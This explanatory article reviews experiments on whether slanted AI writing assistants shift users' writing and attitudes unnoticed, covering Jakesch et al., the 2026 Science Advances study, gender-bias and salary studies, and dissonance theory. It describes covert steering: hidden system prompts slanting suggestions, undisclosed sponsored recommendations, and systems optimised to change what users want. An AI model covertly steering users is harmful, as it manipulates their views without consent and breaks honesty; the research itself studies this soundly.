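# Do AI Suggestions Shift Users' Views and Choices Without Their Awareness?

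## What does it mean to be influenced by an AI suggestion without being aware of it?

AI suggestions are the next words or sentences a writing assistant proposes as a user types, the answers a chatbot gives in conversation, or the products a shopping assistant recommends. Most of these systems now run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text they receive. Hundreds of millions of people write with AI help, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which such a system secretly favours one side of an issue or one product. They measure whether people's views or choices move toward the favoured side or product, and whether people notice.

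"Unaware" can mean several different things in descriptions of these experiments, and a simple case helps to separate them.

### One post and four things to notice

Suppose Ana wants to comment on a proposal to close her city's centre to private cars. She has no settled view. She opens a discussion page that includes a writing assistant and types "I live near the centre and I think". When she pauses, the software sends her text to a language model, and a continuation appears in grey: "closing it to cars would make the streets safer for children." She presses a key to accept it. She writes the next sentence herself, about her elderly father, who needs lifts to the doctor. When she pauses again, the assistant suggests a sentence about cities that run shuttle buses for people like him. She keeps half of it and rewrites the rest. After a few more sentences, she posts her comment. In a survey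 the next day, she says she "somewhat" supports the closure.

Nearly every sentence the assistant suggested supported the closure. A consistent tendency like this is a slant, whatever its cause. Ana's expressed opinion is the position readers would find in her post, and her attitude is the position she reports in the survey. The two can differ, because a person may accept a convenient sentence without believing it.

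Ana could miss four things. She may not notice that the suggestions lean one way (a lack of awareness of slant). She may not notice that her view has changed since she started writing. She may know that it has changed but not that the suggestions changed it (a lack of awareness of influence). And if somebody wanted her to reach that view, she may not realise it.

Psychologists made most of these distinctions long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of how well people can report on their own thinking, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) distinguished being unaware of a stimulus, being unaware of one's response to it, and being unaware that the stimulus affected the response. They also distinguished knowing one's current view from knowing that it has changed. For example, Ana can correctly report that she is somewhat in favour without realising that she thought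 otherwise last week. Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, asked researchers to specify what consumers are unaware of: the feature of the environment that triggers a mental process, the process itself, or its outcome. Neither list includes the intent of whoever arranged the stimulus, which is a problem when the stimulus is a commercial product.

With small changes to Ana's case, she could be aware of some of the four and not others. She might see that the assistant favours the closure, delete several of its sentences and feel sure that it had no effect on her, though her attitude may still have changed. Or she might be aware of the influence but not the slant, saying that what the assistant told her about the shuttle buses settled the matter, and thinking it gave her a fair picture because she cannot see the sentences about lost trade that it left out.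 She might also remember being doubtful on Monday, know that she is in favour on Wednesday, and attribute the change to a talk with a neighbour. She can also be wrong about intent, either by accusing the software company of political motives when nobody chose the slant, or by dismissing the slant as a quirk when a bicycle-hire firm paid for it.

An outsider can see the slant by reading the suggestions, and could tell whether Ana's view moved by comparing her answers from before and after she wrote the post. Instructions, contracts and internal messages could show intent, if anyone released them. No record can show whether the suggestions influenced her, because nobody can observe what she would have answered had she written the same post without the assistant.

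### Where a slant comes from

A model acquires its tendencies in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on judgements of its output, so that it behaves as a useful assistant. Researchers disagree about which stage contributes more. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a strong correlation between the political stances in training data and the behaviour of the resulting models, which was already present in most base models (those that have only gone through pretraining). *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues that on geopolitical questions, such as whose military action was justified, bias instead enters in post-training, and that the language of the user's prompt can amplify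 it.

Both may be right about different biases. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that what it calls deep bias stays close to its pretrained level through later training, while shallow bias keeps growing. By the paper's measure, the total proportion of bias rose from 35.8% after an initial round of post-training on example answers to 46.2% and then 51.5% after two more rounds. However, the three works examined different kinds of bias, and the correlation Ceron and colleagues found does not establish a cause.

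Ordinary design choices can slant a model without anyone intending it. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that the region a model comes from affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules its developer applies. But the training data may itself reflect someone's intent. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, present evidence that government control of the media shapes model output through the training data. A state that controls its newspapers to influence a domestic audience could therefore slant a foreign company's model without trying to, although Waight and colleagues warn that states now have more reason to try. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines a clearer case of intent, in which the Chinese government legally requires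 companies to keep politically sensitive content out of their models' answers.

In an intermediate case, training rewards influence that no person planned. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe systems that developers optimise for human reactions such as approval, clicks or watch time. Such a system may score better by changing what people want than by giving them what they already want. Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive, and attribute intent to a system only where its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning toward some objective. They say designers remain responsible either way.

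A system prompt can slant a model's suggestions far more quickly than training can. It is a set of instructions that the operator, the company running the product, gives to the model and that the user normally does not see. One line asking for the benefits of car-free streets would have been enough to produce Ana's suggestions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduces the document setting out how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, developers may set content preferences but may not present the model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. The existence of this rule doesn't show how often developers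 break it. Operators can also slant suggestions unintentionally. For example, one who asks for a cheerful, positive tone may get kinder sentences about whatever proposal the user is discussing.

Paid placement, in which an outside party pays for favourable mention or a higher ranking, always involves intent. It also conceals who wanted the recommendation there, unless the product clearly marks it as an advertisement.

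### Latent persuasion and covert steering

The term "latent persuasion" comes from a writing-assistant experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. It means influence that arises because a model makes some views easier to express than others. They extend an older idea that people often take the option that requires the least effort, such as the one already ticked on a form. With one keystroke, Ana can say that the streets would be safer, but she would have to write every word herself to say that shops would lose trade. This influence can arise without anyone planning it. Jakesch and colleagues note that a model may be opinionated "by accident", and *Reactive Writers* (2026) includes writing assistants among the algorithms that can affect public opinion without being designed to.

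Covert steering means deliberately moving a user toward a view or choice while hiding the attempt. The idea comes from the philosophy of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating people as influencing their decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert in this sense when people are not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Offering someone reasons or threatening them is open influence. Covert steering is slightly broader than manipulation in this sense because it does not require exploiting a weakness. It is close to the definition of AI manipulation in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), where an AI system covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective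 hidden from the user.

Latent persuasion is a mechanism that can operate with or without a concealed purpose, whereas covert steering requires one. If a lobby group had arranged for a secret instruction in Ana's assistant, the assistant would have steered her covertly through latent persuasion. If the same sentences had come from an accident of the training data, they would have been latent persuasion without steering. If a chatbot argued for the closure while its operator hid that a bus company was paying for the arguments, it would steer Ana covertly, but not through latent persuasion, because it would not make anything easier for her to write.

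Concealment is hard to define. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that "hidden influence" cannot serve as a test until we specify what is hidden. If hiding the use of AI is enough, any unlabeled AI-written text counts as manipulative. The paper adds that many hidden influences are not manipulation and that some manipulation is not hidden. Defining covert steering as a concealed attempt to influence the user specifies what is hidden, but some cases remain borderline. Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree, which seems right for a product whose operator discloses its sponsors deep in the terms of service. Ana's failure to notice is also weak evidence of concealment, since people overlook plain notices too.

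### How an experiment isolates influence

Ana might have moved toward supporting the closure anyway, after thinking about it or following the news. Comparing people who use assistants with people who don't wouldn't resolve this doubt, because the two groups probably already differ in age, work and politics. Experimenters therefore randomly assign who gets the slanted assistant. This makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would readily produce is evidence that the assistant caused it.

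Participants who do not get the slanted assistant form the control group, and what they get instead determines what the comparison measures. If they write unaided, the result mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of having any assistant. Giving them a balanced assistant, or comparing two assistants with opposite slants, better isolates the effect of the slant. Experimenters then have independent readers judge the opinions expressed in the posts, and they survey participants about their attitudes, because a difference in the posts alone might show only that people accepted convenient sentences. Some experimenters also ask about attitudes beforehand, which reveals change within each person, but people who have just stated a view may stick to it.

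In a hypothetical experiment, 400 people write about the car closure, 200 with a slanted assistant and 200 with a balanced one. Afterwards, 100 people (50%) in the slanted group support the closure, compared with 80 (40%) in the balanced group. The difference is 10 percentage points. "25% more supporters" describes the same result but sounds bigger. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.3 to 19.7 points, so the effect could be close to zero or close to 20 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. With 1,600 people and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 5 to 15 points.

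Suppose the participants also rate their support from 1 to 7. The slanted group averages 4.3 and the control group 4.0, and individual scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of their spread) of 1.5. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

d = (4.3 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.2

Dividing by the spread lets readers compare studies that used different scales. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the slanted group score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

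If an experimenter tests twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the assistant affects, one on average will still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Preregistration guards against presenting that result as the finding, because researchers record their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they collect data. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, that surveyed participants' attitudes after the writing task.

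These figures describe groups, so they are limited evidence about awareness. The 10 points in the invented example are a net difference of 20 people in 200. The assistant may have won over exactly 20, or won over 30 and put off 10, and we can't calculate whether Ana was one of them. If 180 people in the slanted group said that the assistant had not changed whether they supported the closure, all 180 could be right. A measurable effect on a group is therefore not enough to show that people who deny being influenced are mistaken, even when many people deny it.

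## Do slanted writing suggestions change what people write and think?

Researchers first tested slanted suggestions on restaurant and film reviews. Jakesch and colleagues note that those experiments indicated that a biased assistant may affect what people write. In their own 2023 experiment, they chose a public issue and added a survey to check whether people's attitudes shifted along with their writing.

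### A post about social media

The team recruited 1,506 US adults through the paid-study website Prolific. Participants saw a mock Reddit discussion page and had to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers chose this question because people have mixed views on it and are willing to think it over. That makes their views easier to influence, and the researchers left open whether people with entrenched opinions would respond the same way. They randomly assigned 507 participants to write unaided, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to write with one that opposed it.

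The assistant worked much like the one in Ana's example. Whenever a participant stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the software sent the text so far to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. About a second and a half after the pause, a suggested continuation began to appear letter by letter, at an uneven pace that imitated a co-author typing. The participant could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, request a different suggestion, or keep writing.

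The researchers slanted the suggestions with instructions that participants could not see. Before sending a participant's text to the model, the software added a line asking it to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. In early trials, when someone argued firmly for the other side, the model continued their argument despite this line. The researchers then inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, which returned the continuation to the assigned side. They also tried fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples), but the fine-tuned models did not express the intended opinion consistently.

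Raters later judged a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of the full sentences supported the assigned side and 8% were balanced. When the model only finished a sentence that the participant had begun, 62% of its suggestions supported the assigned side. Jakesch and colleagues made the slant strong on purpose, to learn what such a tool could do, and they expect most products in use to be less clearly slanted.

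To measure expressed opinion, they split the posts into 9,223 sentences and paid 500 other people to judge whether each sentence argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When more than one person judged a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). Those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24).

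These ratios make most sense as a doubling of the odds, because they come from a logistic regression, which works in odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Doubling the odds raises the share of critical sentences from 38% to about 55%, and the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%. If the critical assistant had doubled the share of critical sentences itself, that share would have reached 76%, which does not fit the average scores in the paper. The averages are simpler to interpret. On a scale from −1 (every sentence critical) to 1 (every sentence favourable), each assisted group differed from the control group by about 0.29, an effect size of d = 0.5.

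Most participants did not simply accept whatever text the model offered, even though they were paid and accepting it would have let them finish sooner. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and about 25% jointly with the model, typically by starting a sentence and letting the model finish it. They accepted only 11.5% whole. About one person in four accepted nothing, while one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post.

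The effect was still larger among people who wrote quickly. The average difference from the control group was 0.38 among participants who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes, which is smaller but still clearly above zero. Participants set their own pace, though, and those who rushed may differ from others in ways that also make them easier to influence. The comparison therefore shows that the effect isn't limited to hurried writers, but we can't tell from it how much of the effect hurrying caused.

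Participants then took a survey. The main question, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?", came a little way in so that it did not directly follow the writing task. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% in the group with the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers the other way (d = 0.19). Both effects are small, less than half the size of the effect on the posts, as one would expect if some people accepted sentences they did not believe.

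The slant of the suggestions probably explains these results. The control group wrote without an assistant, but having one can't by itself explain why the two assisted groups moved in opposite directions.

Another possibility is that participants guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. When asked about the study's purpose, about 14% mentioned that it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. Most of them would have had to change their answers to produce the whole ten-point difference in the survey, which seems unlikely, although a few may have done so.

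The researchers did not measure participants' views beforehand, which is a harder gap to fill. To avoid committing people to a view before they wrote, they asked at the end of the study what participants had believed before the discussion. The assistants affected even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. If the recollections moved toward the assistant's side, as the attitudes did, then some participants misremembered their earlier view or adjusted their answer to match their current one. Participants who sincerely believed they had always held their current view would not notice that it had changed.

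### How much of this the writers noticed

Jakesch and colleagues asked the roughly 1,000 participants who had an assistant whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view said the suggestions were not, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Of the participants whose opinion the assistant supported, 84% said it was knowledgeable and had expertise, and only 15% of those it contradicted said it lacked these qualities.

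People seem to have noticed the slant more easily when they disagreed with it, plausibly because a suggestion that contradicts what someone is about to write interrupts them. Still, most of those who disagreed did not report the slant, even though it was very strong. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, partly because the researchers sorted people into "agreed" and "disagreed" using their recollected opinions, which the assistants had affected.

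Participants who agreed with the assistant were the least likely to notice its slant but the most likely to say it had influenced them. Of this group, 34% said that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed had also accepted more of its suggestions, so they had more influence to report. Ana would fit this pattern if she thought that a fair-minded assistant had told her something useful about shuttle buses.

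Jakesch and colleagues conclude from answers like these that participants were often unaware of both the model's opinion and its influence. The evidence that they were unaware of the opinion is much stronger. Every assistant was slanted, so participants who called the suggestions balanced were usually mistaken, if the question measured what it was meant to measure. There is no similar way to check whether participants who denied being influenced were wrong. Between a fifth and a third of participants said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking. The net shift of ten percentage points could have come from fewer people than that, so many of those who denied being influenced could have been right.

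### Five more topics from largely the same team

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments that fill some of the gaps left by the 2023 experiment. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, led the work. It extends the earlier finding to new topics and newer models, but it is not an independent check, because four of its six authors also worked on the 2023 experiment.

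Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes both experiments and quotes Williams-Ceci on them. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about the use of standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-3.5, about 24 words at a time and all favouring testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, so the researchers could separate the effect of writing with suggestions from the effect of reading the arguments. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

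According to Dolan, people who had used the assistant ended nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the scale, on which 1 meant no, 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant yes. An average difference of half a point would result if half the group moved up one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes, and the other half didn't move. Some of the people whose views shifted had accepted none of the suggested text.

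The effect of nearly half a point looks larger than the one from 2023, although the two are hard to compare directly. Scores on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation between about 1 and 1.4, which would make this effect a d of roughly a third to a half, compared with about 0.2 for the social media posts. The model was more capable, but the topic and survey had also changed, so we can't infer much from the comparison about whether better models persuade more. This experiment had no group with the opposite slant, though the mere presence of an assistant seems unlikely to make people favour standardised tests more.

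In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers added a measurement missing from the first by asking participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task, long enough for them to feel less bound by their earlier answers. They randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from rock. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In one example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

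Dolan reports that participants who had the assistant moved from their earlier positions toward the side it favoured, while the control group showed no such shift. This is stronger evidence of change than the 2023 survey offered, because the researchers measured the shift directly instead of inferring it from a difference between groups. A general drift toward one political side is also unlikely to explain the result, because the study included both liberal and conservative slants. However, the effect is an average and does not identify which individuals the assistant influenced.

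Press accounts are less clear about how far people moved in the second experiment. Dolan gives the half-point figure for the first experiment only, while Science News gives it for the study as a whole. It is safer to apply the figure only to standardised testing and to treat the results on the other four topics as evidence of the shift's direction, not its size. An earlier preprint of the same study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the opinions people expressed in their essays also moved toward the assistant's side.

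Most participants again missed the slant. About three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Dolan reports that most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. Telling people about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* adds that people tended not to notice that their thinking had changed. This is a separate claim, because the answers Dolan describes concern only the assistant's influence. Researchers could test whether people notice the change by asking them to recall the answer they gave weeks earlier and comparing their recollection with the recorded answer. The second experiment's design would allow this.

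The study and the 2023 experiment together cover six topics and three generations of OpenAI's models, and on each topic attitudes moved toward the side the researchers had chosen. This is fairly good evidence for the direction of the effect when people write one short piece with a strongly slanted assistant and answer a survey soon afterwards. Dolan notes that the researchers measured only short-term effects. These studies don't show whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

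### A null result with nothing to pass on

Not every experiment with writing suggestions has found an effect. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) tested whether gender bias in a language model would carry over into the writing of people who use it. They collected reviews in German from 231 students. Of these, 52 took part in a university class and received general advice on their reviews, such as to shorten their sentences. The other 179, recruited online, assessed the strengths and weaknesses of a business plan. Forty of them wrote unaided, and the rest received suggested next sentences from either GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

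The researchers scored each review for gender bias by counting how often each word appeared near male words and how often near female ones. A score above zero meant that words tended to appear more often near male words, and a score below zero meant the reverse. All the groups averaged close to zero, and the differences between those who had suggestions and those who did not were easily small enough to be due to chance. Wambsganss and colleagues describe this as grounds for optimism about AI writing support in classrooms, where bias in the model does not carry over to students' writing.

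But the suggestions had no measurable slant either. When the researchers scored the suggested sentences in the same way, all three models scored within a ten-thousandth of a point of zero. They did find some bias in GPT-2's numerical representations of words, where career terms lay much closer to male names than to female ones, although a similar test on whole sentences found nothing significant. The task gave this bias little chance to appear in the suggestions, because the business plan concerned ski instruction, which Wambsganss and colleagues acknowledge is a neutral subject.

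The students received no slanted suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether such suggestions influence writers. It does show that a bias somewhere in a model does not necessarily reach the user, so an audit of the model alone may not be enough to predict influence. Even if the students had received slanted suggestions, the result would be weak evidence because the samples were small. With 40 to 50 people in each online group, an experiment will usually detect only differences of about d = 0.6 or more, and the effect on the posts about social media was smaller than that.

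Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, set out to repeat the design with an assistant they had first shown to be biased. They gave 123 undergraduates a short biography of a fictional student and asked each to write a career plan for that student. The biographies came in pairs that were identical except for the name and pronouns, so half of the participants wrote about a man and half about a woman with the same record. Participants wrote without AI, with a neutral assistant, or with an assistant whose system prompt steered it toward stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women, without disclosing this. Those with an assistant had to consult it at least three times in a chat window. It did not complete their sentences as they typed, and they wrote the final text themselves. All participants worked in a supervised laboratory, where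 they could not use other AI tools.

Before involving any students, the researchers had the model write 1,600 career plans on its own. A separate program sorted each sentence as "agentic" (about achievement, independence or pursuing goals) or "communal" (about warmth and cooperation). With the neutral instructions, the model wrote almost equally agentic plans for men and women. With the biased instructions, the share of agentic sentences for women fell from 59% to 29%, while the share for men hardly changed.

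The students' essays followed the same pattern, in a weaker form:

| Condition | Agentic sentences, plans for men | Agentic sentences, plans for women | Plans recommending a job that matched the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 63% | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| Biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 30 of 42 (71%) |

Students who wrote unaided already described women as less agentic than men with the same record. The biased assistant roughly doubled that gap, entirely by making the descriptions of women less agentic. In the neutral group, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that a carefully configured assistant may reduce stereotyping. That is possible, but the results for the neutral and unaided groups are too close to establish it. Hossain and colleagues also describe participants with the biased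 assistant as nearly four times as likely as those with the neutral one to recommend a stereotypical job, but this is a ratio of odds, as with the social media posts. The proportions were 71% with the biased assistant and 39% with the neutral one, a little less than a twofold difference.

The experiment had only about 20 essays for each combination of assistant and gender, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, and small experiments that find a clear effect tend to overestimate it. The direction is convincing because the students' essays changed in the same lopsided way as the model's own. But the experiment did not measure the students' beliefs about women, so it does not show that those changed. Hossain and colleagues' claim that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes" through such an assistant goes further than their data.

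None of the 42 participants with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions, and neither did any of the 41 with the neutral one. With only 42 people, the true share who would notice could still be as high as about 7%. The design also made the slant unusually hard to see, because the assistant treated men and women differently but each participant wrote about only one person. Anyone who received suggestions for a woman's career never saw what the assistant would have suggested for a man with the same record, and so couldn't make the comparison that would have exposed the slant. The same would be true of most people who ask an assistant for help with a single letter of recommendation.

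However, these participants leaned toward saying that the AI had influenced their career recommendation. On a scale from 1 to 5, those with the biased assistant rated its influence at 3.50 on average, and those with the neutral one at 3.71. They were apparently willing to admit that an assistant had shaped their work, but unable to tell that it had shaped it in a particular direction.

### Topics, style and salaries

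An assistant can favour a subject or a way of writing as well as an opinion. In one experiment, reported in a paper in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, 200 people introduced themselves to strangers using suggestions from a model trained to favour interests, work or hospitality as topics. The researchers cautiously conclude that such an assistant may change which topics people talk about. This kind of slant would be difficult to object to in any single sentence, because everything the writer says about herself can be true even if the assistant influenced what she chose to mention.

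Similar evidence comes from *Reactive Writers*, which combines an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions with interviews with 19 people who had just used a slanted assistant. Topics that appeared in the assistant's suggestions were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The interviewees had not noticed this influence and felt in full control of their writing because they could always edit the final text. They did have that control over the text, but it did not make them aware of where their ideas had come from.

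Another experiment tested how a model's own Western leaning would affect the writing style of users from elsewhere. The 118 participants, from India and the United States, completed writing tasks grounded in their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved American participants more effort than Indian participants, and led the Indian participants to adopt Western styles of writing. This result is closer to unplanned latent persuasion than those of the other experiments, which used hidden prompts. However, the experiment does not show whether any participants came to prefer the Western style.

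The most practical of these outcomes is pay. The University of Chicago reports that in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, a study by its researchers Mina Lee, Alicia Liu and Xuechunzi Bai, 672 participants read the résumés of two closely matched candidates, Jennifer and John, for a junior financial analyst job. Participants then wrote an evaluation of each candidate from memory while an AI assistant suggested short phrases. The phrases for John were always neutral. Depending on the participant, the phrases for Jennifer were about competence, such as "analytical and logical approach", about warmth, such as "warm and friendly", or neutral.

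Participants then recommended a salary for each candidate. Those who had received neutral or warm phrases offered Jennifer significantly less than John, but the difference largely disappeared among those who had received the phrases about competence. The competence group also rated Jennifer as more competent and were more willing to trust her to lead a difficult project, but they were less likely to say they would enjoy working with her. Psychologists have often observed this penalty for women who come across as assertive.

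The suggestions affected a decision about a hypothetical person as well as the text. Many people would welcome the direction of that change, but the effect does not depend on whether the slant is a good one. If an employer installed such an assistant without telling its managers what the phrases were for, the employer would be covertly steering them toward fairer pay. The loss of likeability also shows that a slant can have effects its designer did not want. Lee and her colleagues supplied phrases about competence, and participants drew their own conclusions about what Jennifer would be like as a colleague.

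Counter-stereotypical suggestions do not always work, either. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Baumler and Daumé (2026) in which people wrote stories with predictive text. Biased suggestions made the stories more stereotypical, but stereotypical tendencies persisted when the model suggested single words that went against the stereotype. The salary result may differ because a phrase such as "confidence in financial math" gives the writer a complete judgement of a candidate, whereas a single word leaves the rest of the sentence to her. The tasks may also matter, because a story gives the writer far more freedom than an evaluation of a candidate whose résumé she has just read.

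## Why would writing with suggestions move an opinion?

Ana may have ended up supporting the closure because the assistant's sentences taught her something, or because she trusted its judgement. Alternatively, the act of writing the post may have changed her mind, whoever supplied the words. Jakesch and colleagues discuss versions of all three possibilities. Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 study, attributes the shift at least partly to the writing, and in Dolan's article she lists three ways this could work, all from older social psychology. That makes five explanations, which predict different things:

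| Explanation | Why Ana's view would move | When the shift should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| New information | She learns that other cities run shuttle buses and finds the point convincing | The arguments are good and new to her |
| Deference | She takes the assistant for an expert and adopts its position | She thinks highly of the assistant |
| Cognitive dissonance | Her post claims more than she believes, which is uncomfortable, so she brings her belief into line | She disagreed beforehand and had little outside reason to write what she did |
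| Self-perception | She treats her own post as evidence of what she thinks | Her views were vague and the words seem to be hers |
| Biased scanning | Arguments for the closure come to mind when she answers the survey, and arguments against it don't | She has just spent time on one side's arguments only |

Several of these could be true at once, for different people or for the same person.

### Older experiments on arguing for a position

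In the 1950s, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King asked people to improvise a speech for a position they disagreed with. The speakers' opinions moved toward that position, and further than those of people who only heard a speech or read a prepared one aloud. Janis and King thought the improvisers convinced themselves by coming up with arguments.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) summarise that work in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* and propose a different explanation. Someone who believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite knows two things that do not fit together, and can ease this "dissonance" by changing the belief. They describe the total dissonance as depending on D / (D + C), where D is everything the person knows that clashes with the statement and C is everything that fits with it. A good outside reason for making the statement, such as a large payment,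 increases C and reduces the dissonance, so a bigger payment should produce less change of opinion.

To test this, they had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. An interviewer later asked everyone to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who were not asked to tell anyone this, +1.35 among those paid $1, and −0.05 among those paid $20. Each group had only 20 students, but the difference between the two paid groups was in the direction the theory predicted. Raters who read transcripts of the conversations found that the $1 students had not argued more inventively or convincingly, so better improvising does not explain the difference.

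In 2024, researchers repeated a later version of this procedure with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote an essay against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from students who wrote about something neutral. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who could choose whether to write the essay were no more likely to change their attitude than those who had to write it. Dissonance theory predicts more change among those who could choose, because being ordered to write the essay justifies it, much as $20 justified the lie. The replication therefore supports the claim that writing changes attitudes more strongly than it supports dissonance as the reason.

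Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains attitude change without assuming that people feel any discomfort. *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (Greenwald, 1975) quotes Bem's postulates that people partly infer their own attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, and that when their inner sense of an attitude is weak, they are in the position of an outside observer. A student paid $1 to praise the pegs may conclude from his own words that he liked them, while one paid $20 can explain his praise by the money. On this theory, Ana is a good candidate for influence because she had no settled view.

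Biased scanning develops Janis and King's idea. According to a 1965 statement quoted in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969), people who have to argue for a side recall and invent arguments for it, then consider those arguments with an open mind. Some versions add that a larger reward makes people search harder, but the two experiments in *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* did not support this. The size of the payment affected neither which arguments people sought out nor how far their attitudes moved. In Williams-Ceci's simpler version, which does not depend on reward, the favoured viewpoints become more accessible in working memory. With an AI assistant, the writer does not have to search for arguments, because one side's arguments keep appearing on the screen.

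### Reading the arguments or writing with them

In the 2026 study, one group read a list of the model's arguments for standardised testing before writing. Dolan reports that suggestions during writing had a stronger effect than the list. This is the best evidence that information alone doesn't explain the shift in opinion. If only the content of the arguments mattered, the two should have worked about equally well.

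However, people may also read suggestions more carefully than a list and learn more from them. Someone can skim a list in a few seconds, whereas suggestions arrive one at a time, when the writer is looking for something to say, and continue her own sentence. The comparison shows that the way people receive the arguments matters, but better learning could be part of the reason. The arguments themselves may also account for some of the shift, because a weaker effect from the list doesn't mean it had no effect.

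The result partly resembles Janis and King's finding that improvising a speech changed people's opinions more than hearing one. But their improvisers had to think up their own arguments, whereas an assistant supplies them. A participant who accepts whole sentences is more like someone reading out a prepared speech, which changed opinions less than improvising did. If the parallel holds, people who rework suggestions in their own words should shift their opinions more than people who accept them whole.

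The list may be weaker evidence about deference, because it would have carried the model's authority only if readers knew where it came from. Jakesch and colleagues found that most participants considered the assistant knowledgeable, which deference requires. But participants gave these ratings afterwards, and they may have credited the assistant with expertise because they had come to agree with it. The researchers also presented it as a tool without a personality, and participants' comments did not suggest that they felt obliged to go along with it. Deference also fits poorly with the 2026 study. Telling people that an adviser is biased should make them trust it less, but the warnings in that study did not reduce the shift.

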